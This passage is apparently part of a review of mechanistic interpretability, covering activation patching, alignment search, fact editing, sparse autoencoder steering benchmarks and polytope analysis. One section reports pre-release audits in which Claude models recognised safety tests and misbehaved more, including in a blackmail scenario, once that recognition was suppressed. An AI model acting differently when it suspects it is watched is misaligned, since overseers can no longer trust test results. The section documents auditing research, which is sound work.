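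Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations in their MLP layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions do not affect anything that follows. Makelov and colleagues searched one of these layers for a direction that records whether the repeated name comes first or second. They chose layer 8 (counting from 0), between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP layer contributed little. For comparison, they also searched at the same point in the residual stream, the running sum that all components read from and add to.

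The percentages below show how much of the logit difference each patch removed on average. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has a higher logit than the correct one on average.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

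In the MLP layer, most of the direction's effect vanishes when the part that cannot influence the output by itself is removed, and copying the entire layer slightly helps the model. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, whereas two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The residual stream is a safer place to search because everything at that token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

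Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names and templates that were not used in the search, so simple memorisation does not explain the MLP result. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, which contained no learned information about names, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They think the patches reveal real facts about distributed representations.

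They first apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the three-unit network. A change of (0, −1, 2) has no effect on the output, so even the third unit, which carries the number, has a disconnected part. Removing it shrinks the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a patch from 5 into 1 then raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone accepts.

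This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Patching along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives a patch of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy. Rescaling also removes it for the suspicious diagonal, because in a network with a single output number both directions have the same connected part. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here, and the example is weak evidence for either side. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden units would make the diagonal play the role of the third unit. Their case about real models relies on treating heads and MLP layers as meaningful boundaries that a rotation should not cross.

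Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on the example. Activations vary across inputs in many dimensions, and there is no reason for them to stay constant in the dimensions that do not affect later layers. A faithful representation may therefore have a disconnected part too. This is plausible, but it does not explain why copying the whole MLP layer fails. Makelov and colleagues consider whether the layer contains two real signals that cancel, but they think this is unlikely because the same argument would imply such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating heads.

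The reply is stronger on measurement. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but flipped only 4.2% of the predictions, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. A patch that moves the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also remove about half the logit difference while changing no answer. Makelov and colleagues respond in their paper that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently removes half the difference matters even if it rarely decides the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

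When Wu and colleagues ran the search, they reached 11% accuracy in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the attention output, 4% in the MLP layer, and about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8. The attention heads in that layer therefore add most of the information. Accuracy fell most when they left out heads 6 and 10, which are both S-inhibition heads in the original circuit. The two sides thus agree about where GPT-2 keeps the position signal, but disagree about what to call a direction that works when patched in a component that doesn't carry the signal. The simplest way to detect such a direction is to patch the whole component, which doesn't require choosing a direction.

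### Finding a fact and changing it

An edit at some location may change a model's output even if the information isn't stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested how closely the places where edits work match the places where facts are stored. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and then restores activations from a run without the noise. The more a restored activation raises the probability of the right answer, the more information about the fact it presumably carries.

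Earlier researchers had used average tracing results to decide where to apply ROME, a method for overwriting a fact. ROME changes one weight matrix in an MLP layer so that the layer outputs a chosen vector when it processes the subject. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

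The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME works nearly everywhere. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, for edits that erased or strengthened an existing fact, and for other measures of success, including whether the new fact carried over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noisy input and the same target, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

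They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. Makelov and colleagues add a mechanism, showing that over a range of layers in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the success score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact. This isn't a flaw in editing methods, which are meant to change the model, but it means that a successful edit doesn't prove where the fact was stored.

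For factual recall, researchers test a network and control it with different edits, although the explanation for the popularity of directions treats testing and control as two benefits of the same kind of edit. Researchers can learn about storage from causal tracing, which copies whole activations, but not where to edit. ROME writes a chosen vector and succeeds in layers that may store nothing relevant, so a direction can be useful for control even if it misdescribes the network.

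### When any network fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search assumes that a rotation can separate the variables of an algorithm. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, does not assume this. It defines when a network implements an algorithm by matching interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption by replacing the rotation R with an arbitrary invertible function φ, called an alignment map. The experimenter applies φ to the base and source activations, swaps the chosen coordinates and applies the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary activation.

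They proved that a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to line up with the steps of the algorithm in order.
5. The network solves the task.

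Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network. The second and third assumptions make this possible. If each activation belongs to only one input, φ can identify the input and assign it whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the inverse of φ can pick an activation that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. φ then does the computation, and the network only encodes the inputs and produces the outputs. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

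The assumptions are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for an untrained transformer if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models in practice seem able to produce all their outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, since proving that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. They compared a map that leaves the neurons as they are, a rotation like Geiger and colleagues', and a reversible neural network, which can bend the space but still has an exact inverse. On the task with four objects, the rotation again found the two matches in the early layers and lost them by the third. The reversible network found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the information was still there but the rotation could not reach it. The reversible network also achieved above 80% accuracy on a model with random weights. Accuracy for the algorithm that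 stores only the first object stayed near 50% even with the reversible network, which they attribute to the map still being too small.

They then returned to the indirect-object task with Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested models from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task. The nonlinear map matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000. A rotation came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's own.

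Conversely, several different algorithms can fit the same network, a result for which Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a rule that assigns each one its own block of coordinates, and the dilemma is about how flexible that rule may be.

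### Linearity as a limit on the search

A high score is informative only if the score could have been low. When the map was a rotation, the algorithm that stores the first object got a low score, and so did untrained language models. A sufficiently flexible map can get a high score on almost any network. Linearity is a hypothesis about how networks store information, but assuming it also limits how much of the algorithm the search itself can supply. Researchers therefore have a reason to prefer directions largely regardless of whether the hypothesis is true.

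Restricting the search to linear directions is not always enough to rule out misleading results. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer was linear, and so was the one in random weights. When Geiger and colleagues tested their method on untrained networks in 2023, it stayed at chance for small networks but rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A larger space has more directions to choose from. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations exceeded the model's own accuracy in some cases, which suggests that rotations too can partly learn the task.

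Other limits on the map, such as requiring it to generalise, might be enough without requiring directions. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so the map had not found a general representation of name order. Wu and colleagues had already recommended disjoint training and test examples for rotations. But this check is incomplete, because on other tasks the nonlinear maps did generalise to new test data.

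Researchers can also restrict the size of the map. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with only one or two layers reached a perfect match late in training, while the eight-layer map had one from the start of training. The size of the smallest map that works is therefore evidence about what the model has learned, but it is hard to decide how small a map should be. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, since a complex probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the model, and Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. Comparison with an untrained copy of the network avoids the need for a size threshold because it shows what the map can achieve alone.

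Another safeguard is to fit the map to something other than the output used to judge it. In the Othello work, the probes were trained on the board state, and the edits were tested on the model's predicted moves. Distributed alignment search trains its map on the same kind of output it is later scored on, so a flexible map can score well just by fitting that output.

Sutter and colleagues do not claim that any of these limits solves the problem. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and an explicit compromise between accuracy and complexity otherwise. They say they can't formally justify treating the rotation's close match with the model's performance as evidence for linearity, though they find the inference tempting.

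Past searches don't settle the matter either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no one had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. Most of the searches allowed only linear maps, so they were unlikely to find a nonlinear representation.

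## Sparse autoencoder features: edits that worked and tests of their usefulness

With distributed alignment search, researchers have to propose a variable before looking for the direction that represents it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then work out what each one represents. If this works, they have many directions to edit without guessing in advance which concepts a model uses.

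A successful edit along an SAE direction shows that directions can be edited, but showing that SAEs find the best directions to edit requires a comparison with directions from other methods. The evidence that directions can be edited is much stronger than the evidence that SAEs find the best ones.

### From an activation to a dictionary

Single neurons are poor units because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so it packs their directions closer together than perpendicular. An SAE tries to recover these directions by assuming that each activation uses only a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

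x = f₁(x)v₁ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x).

Researchers call the vectors v₁ to vₙ features. Each has length 1, and together they form the dictionary. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the activation x, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients, and its decoder stores the feature vectors. Training reduces the size of ε(x) while penalising large coefficients, which pushes most coefficients to zero.

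Suppose a dictionary for two-number activations contains v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0. For x = (5.1, 4), the encoder gives v₁, v₂ and v₃ coefficients of 2, 0 and 5. The reconstruction is (5, 4) and the error is (0.1, 0).

To edit a feature, a researcher replaces its coefficient f with a chosen value α, decodes the new coefficients, and adds the original error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out this procedure in full. Since everything except one coefficient stays the same, it reduces to

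x′ = x + (α − f)v.

Ablating v₃ means setting α to 0, which gives (2.1, 0). Raising α to 10 amplifies v₃ and gives (8.1, 8). An SAE edit therefore moves the activation along a fixed direction, like the edits in earlier sections, but the encoder helps determine how far. Ordinary ablation along v₃ would subtract x's whole component in that direction, 6.26, and leave about (1.34, −1.01). This would also remove part of v₁'s contribution, because the two vectors are not perpendicular. The SAE edit leaves v₁'s contribution intact, which is an advantage if the encoder has divided the activation correctly.

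### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used such ablations to repair a linear classifier that had learned to rely on gender when telling professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier took the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as input. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

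Their method, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's decisions on the training data. The quantity of interest is the change in the output when the feature's coefficient goes to zero. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so they approximated the change from gradients at ten points between the actual value and zero. This left 67 features with a large effect.
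2. Read each feature. Marks and colleagues looked at the passages of general text where it was strongest and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original biased data with the features still ablated.

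They never used gender labels or biographies of male nurses or female professors. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. Gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
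| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features ablated by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT outperformed concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text only by how closely its activation matches a list of concept vectors. After retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The comparison doesn't include removing 55 random features, but that could hardly have raised profession accuracy by 27 points while bringing gender accuracy close to chance. The features people picked by reading did as well overall as those picked with gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group.

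This is good evidence that editing directions can be useful. The evidence for SAE directions in particular comes mainly from the comparison with neurons. Marks and colleagues had to abandon a version of SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them, and even neurons chosen with labels did much worse than SAE features. But they did not try removing a single gender direction. A mean-difference vector from the training data would not have helped, because the average male professor differs from the average female nurse in both gender and profession. Someone could have computed a gender vector from other text, but only after suspecting that gender was the problem. The SAE's advantage here was exposing the shortcut without anyone having to name it beforehand. The experiment does not show whether the SAE also removes a known shortcut better than one well-chosen vector would.

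In another experiment, on subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The error terms made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but the model performed much worse when Marks and colleagues removed those in the residual stream. The model was therefore using some information that the dictionary had missed.

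The best-known SAE edit dates from 2024, when Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and so steered the model's answers towards the bridge. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call the example famous in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. It showed that an SAE feature can be used to steer a large commercial model, but one example can't show how often SAE features work or whether an easier method would have done the same.

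### AxBench: the comparison with simple methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They took the concepts from the labels of features in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. Every concept therefore had an SAE feature that supposedly stood for it, which should have favoured the SAEs.

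The methods that learn from examples received 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. This prevents a method from succeeding by just repeating the name of the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions and measured the score on another five.

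They also tested how well each method detects texts that contain the concept. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the four places.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned change to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
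| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuned additions to weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features performed worse than the much simpler mean-difference vectors, but the difference in steering was modest. The mean-difference vector won 58.7% of head-to-head steering comparisons, and both methods steered far less effectively than prompting and fine-tuning.

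ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a multiple of one fixed vector, but Wu and colleagues trained that vector to make the model produce text about the concept. It scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. A single direction can therefore steer much better than the ones SAEs supplied, which suggests that the low scores reflect, at least partly, a weakness of SAEs rather than of directions in general. The SAE features probably scored lower because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that vectors learned this way need not be causally useful for steering.

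The linear probe's directions were among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it, a large-scale example of the difference between reading and editing that Yao and colleagues derived mathematically. Similarly, using the labelled examples to choose features from the SAE dictionary raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

Prompting scored highest even though it requires no knowledge of the model's activations. On the larger Gemma it scored about 1.07, against at most 0.63 for any single direction. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison is unfair in one sense, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a certain kind of output. If directions are popular because of what researchers can do with them, control over ordinary text explains little of their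 popularity, because a few sentences of instructions control the text better.

Wu and colleagues suggested that the SAEs may have done poorly because of their feature labels. A language model had written the labels, which often described particular words and missed more abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label would fail the test even if it steered the model perfectly towards something else.

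### Whether researchers chose the wrong features

Arad and colleagues argue that the trouble lay in how researchers pick features. Researchers usually look at the texts that activate a feature and assume that amplifying it will produce more of the same. But a feature may detect something in the input and have little effect of its own on the output. In one example, strongly amplifying a layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". In contrast, amplifying a layer 22 feature that promoted words for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

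An output score measures a feature's effect on what the model writes. To compute it, researchers compare the feature's vector with the vectors the model uses to score words, and so find the 20 words the feature should promote. They then amplify the feature strongly on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and check how far the highest-ranked of those words has risen. The test takes one run of the model per feature. In the Gemma models, features that matched their input were common in the early layers, features with high output scores were common in the late layers, and few features had both properties.

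Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma, keeping only features whose output score was at least 0.1.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the repeat, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in the repeat, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
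| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is accurate relative to the AxBench figures. But much of that gain was present without filtering, since the unfiltered features already scored higher than in AxBench when they repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and a new sample of instructions. Relative to this new baseline, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that the new instructions or an unstable judge may have caused it.

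Filtering also drops a concept from the average when its feature fails the test, whereas the AxBench scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that an experiment that takes little compute can find them. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match methods that have to handle any concept a user asks for. Finding the good features also required an intervention, because the texts that activate a feature were not enough to predict what editing it would do.

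Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame the labels instead. They gathered posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the SAE features that were active in posts with that tag. After discarding rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature. In several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

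Jørgensen and Hansen's results partly disagree with those of Arad and colleagues. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, performance fell only a little, so features chosen by what activates them could steer. Yet the labelled examples in AxBench had brought no such gain. The contrast may arise because AxBench fixes a concept and selects the best feature for it, even if none fits well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the concepts for which a good feature exists. Their comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as the filtered comparison, because the LoRA score comes from other concepts. Prompting also did better with their simpler labels, so those labels were probably easier targets in general. Even so, the gap between SAE features and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed.

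Other work suggests that picking one best feature may be the wrong approach. SAEs often split a concept across several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks, and that features with similar vectors tended to steer comparably well. An SAE therefore looks more like a source of vectors for building a direction than a list of the model's concepts.

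*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares ablating a whole direction with ablating its SAE parts. Removing a truth probe's direction from one layer changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Ablating 16 of the layer's 16,384 SAE features, chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their estimated effect on the output, changed it on 12.1%. Ablating the 16 features closest to the probe's direction changed it on 6.8%, and ablating random features changed it on 0.7%. A few SAE features therefore accounted for most of the direction's effect, which could help a researcher understand the direction, but removing the whole direction still changed behaviour more often.

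In a 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said it was giving SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites this post.

### Finding variables: SAE features against plain neurons

A vector may steer a model to produce text about a concept without being where the model stores it, so steering scores don't establish where the concept is stored. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested storage more directly. One track of this Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses the interchange interventions described in the previous section to score how well methods locate the variables of a proposed algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed variable records the position of the right answer, so copying it from a run where the answer is third into another run should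 make the model give the letter of the third choice.

The methods differ in how they divide the activation into units to copy. One treats each coordinate, which the benchmark calls a neuron, as a unit. Another uses principal components, and a third uses SAE features. For these three, an optimiser learns which units to copy so that the model's answers match the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search learns its own directions for the same purpose, and the simplest baseline copies the entire activation. The scores below are the percentage of interventions that had the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

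| Units | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | Carrying a one in addition, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. Their full results are, if anything, less favorable to SAE features. They tested both kinds of unit on 16 combinations of model and variable, and SAE features had a lower average across layers than neurons in all 16. At the best layer, SAE features scored higher in only three, by one point each time.

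In the same results, learned directions had the highest layer average on nearly every variable. Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that directions spanning multiple neurons are generally better units than individual neurons. They also note that the learned directions have an advantage over the SAE's, because they are trained to fit the proposed variable, while the SAE's were fixed before anyone proposed one.

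This seems to contradict the subject–verb experiment, where SAE features easily beat neurons, because the two tests measure different things. Marks and colleagues counted how few units they needed, while the benchmark measures how accurately a set of units isolates a variable, whatever the size of the set. An SAE can give a short, readable summary of a computation but lose details that an exact swap requires. The benchmark also doesn't measure readability, which made the classifier edit possible. Nor does it test the SAE's ability to suggest unexpected concepts, because an optimiser selects the units using labelled examples.

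Carrying a one was difficult for every method, and the results in Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute such a variable, or may represent it nonlinearly, in which case no choice of directions would capture it. They designed the track to also accept nonlinear methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from a follow-up competition on the benchmark, includes the same SAE scores for addition and warns that learned features need further validation before anyone can treat them as variables the model uses. Shafran and colleagues report that their Gaussian regions beat the unsupervised methods on two of the tasks.

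*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026), which used the benchmark, added two reasons to read its scores carefully. On multiple-choice questions, the best place to intervene moved from the answer's letter in early layers to the last token in late ones, which neither the average nor the maximum score shows. On the questions about cities, the accuracy of the paper's own method followed that of a random subspace at every layer. The original benchmark has no random subspace among its baselines, so small differences on that task, such as 64 for SAE features against 66 for neurons, mean little. The gaps on multiple-choice questions are harder to dismiss because they are larger.

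### Steering in a pre-release audit

Prompting works better than directions for getting a certain kind of text, but some changes are hard to make with a prompt. For example, a safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Telling the model that the situation is real may only make it more likely to treat it as a test, whereas changing its activations adds no such statement to the prompt.

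Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stress-tested the model's alignment in unusual and extreme scenarios, as described in its *System Card* (2025). In one scenario, a series of emails was designed to trick the model into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, researchers found internal representations that became active in response to these emails and seemed to encode that the situation was artificial. When they suppressed these representations by steering the model, its responses mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

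Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests had become more pronounced during training and "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior, even when not explicitly verbalized". It did not conclude that the model was secretly misaligned. Transformer reports that Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models even with the representations suppressed. The edit therefore changed how much a good test result could reassure Anthropic, a use of directions that prompting could not easily have replaced.

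Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Misaligned behaviour rose again, most of all in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to the commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview that April also used SAE features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that audit, describes an SAE trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, with features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to find which features mattered causally. This fits the role SAE features had in the classifier experiment, where people used them to learn what to look for, but it doesn't show that they are the best vectors to steer with.

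Such checks are still needed. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion that a task was an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Researchers need controls to tell whether steering changes behaviour by reducing test awareness. A team at the UK AI Security Institute replicated the Opus 4.6 method on the blackmail scenario, steering at all layers at once and checking that the model could still do mathematics and call software tools. The news site gentic.news reports that control vectors changed behaviour as much as the vectors meant to represent evaluation awareness. If the same is true of Anthropic's own models, the extra misbehaviour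 under steering may not come from removing the model's belief that it is being tested.

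## The polytope lens: regions as units, without an edit of their own

Sparse autoencoders keep the direction as the basic unit and supply many more directions. Some of the researchers behind the early work on sparse autoencoders had first tried a different unit. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed describing a network by its polytopes, the regions of activation space on which it computes a single affine function. This description is mathematically exact for many networks, but Conjecture, the AI safety company where they did the work, concluded within months that it had almost no practical use.

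### How a network cuts up a space

The simplest common unit in a neural network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise. With two inputs, the points where the result equals zero form a line, and the neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other. With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane. Several neurons together divide the input space into flat-sided pieces called polytopes, some of which extend to infinity.

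Take a network with two inputs and two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and let its output be y = h₂ − h₁. It answers "class A" when y is positive and "class B" when y is negative. An input's spline code lists which neurons are on, with 1 for on and 0 for off. At (2, 1) the two sums are −1 and 1, so the code is 01. All inputs with the same code go through the same affine map.

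| Spline code | Where it applies | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 4 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 4 − x₁ − x₂ |
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 4 and x₁ > x₂ | 4 − 2x₂ |

These four rows describe the network completely. In a deeper network, the map for a given code comes from setting the weights and constants of every "off" neuron to zero and multiplying the layers together. Polytopes that share a boundary have codes that differ in one place, so their maps are usually similar.

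The name "spline code" comes from a theory that Balestriero and Baraniuk published in 2018. A max-affine spline is a function of the form

z(x) = max(a₁·x + b₁, …, a_R·x + b_R).

Each term is an affine piece, and taking the maximum selects the right piece at every point without a separate list of regions. A ReLU has two pieces, one of which is always zero. A layer is a set of these splines, one per neuron, and a network is a chain of layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still builds on this theory.

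The number of regions grows very fast. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give the maximum for one layer of n neurons with d inputs as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, i) for i from 0 to the smaller of n and d. Three neurons with two inputs can make seven regions, one fewer than the number of possible codes, because three lines cannot cut a plane into eight pieces. A hundred neurons can make 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. Later layers cut each existing region again, along boundaries that bend where they cross earlier ones. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and four neurons per layer that has 4^L regions after L layers, so ten layers, with 40 neurons in total, make over a million regions.

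### What directions leave out

One of Black and colleagues' two complaints about directions was that they overlap when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so an activation along one also has a component along others. Networks can use their nonlinear units to suppress this interference, but a list of directions doesn't describe how.

Their other complaint was that scaling up an activation can change the predicted class. If a direction stands for a concept, a larger activation along it should give more of the same concept. In the example network, (2, 1) gives y = 1 and class A, but (6, 3), which has the same direction and three times the length, gives y = −2 and class B. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found that scaling up a hidden activation from a photo of a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah.

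"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" still uses directions. It notes that scaled activations often landed on related classes, such as cheetahs and other big cats. Inside one polytope the network is affine, so directions there behave as expected. The hope was that polytope boundaries would mark how far a direction keeps its meaning. Since a single polytope is usually too small to correspond to a concept, the paper's proposed unit of meaning is a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps.

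### Three predictions and their tests

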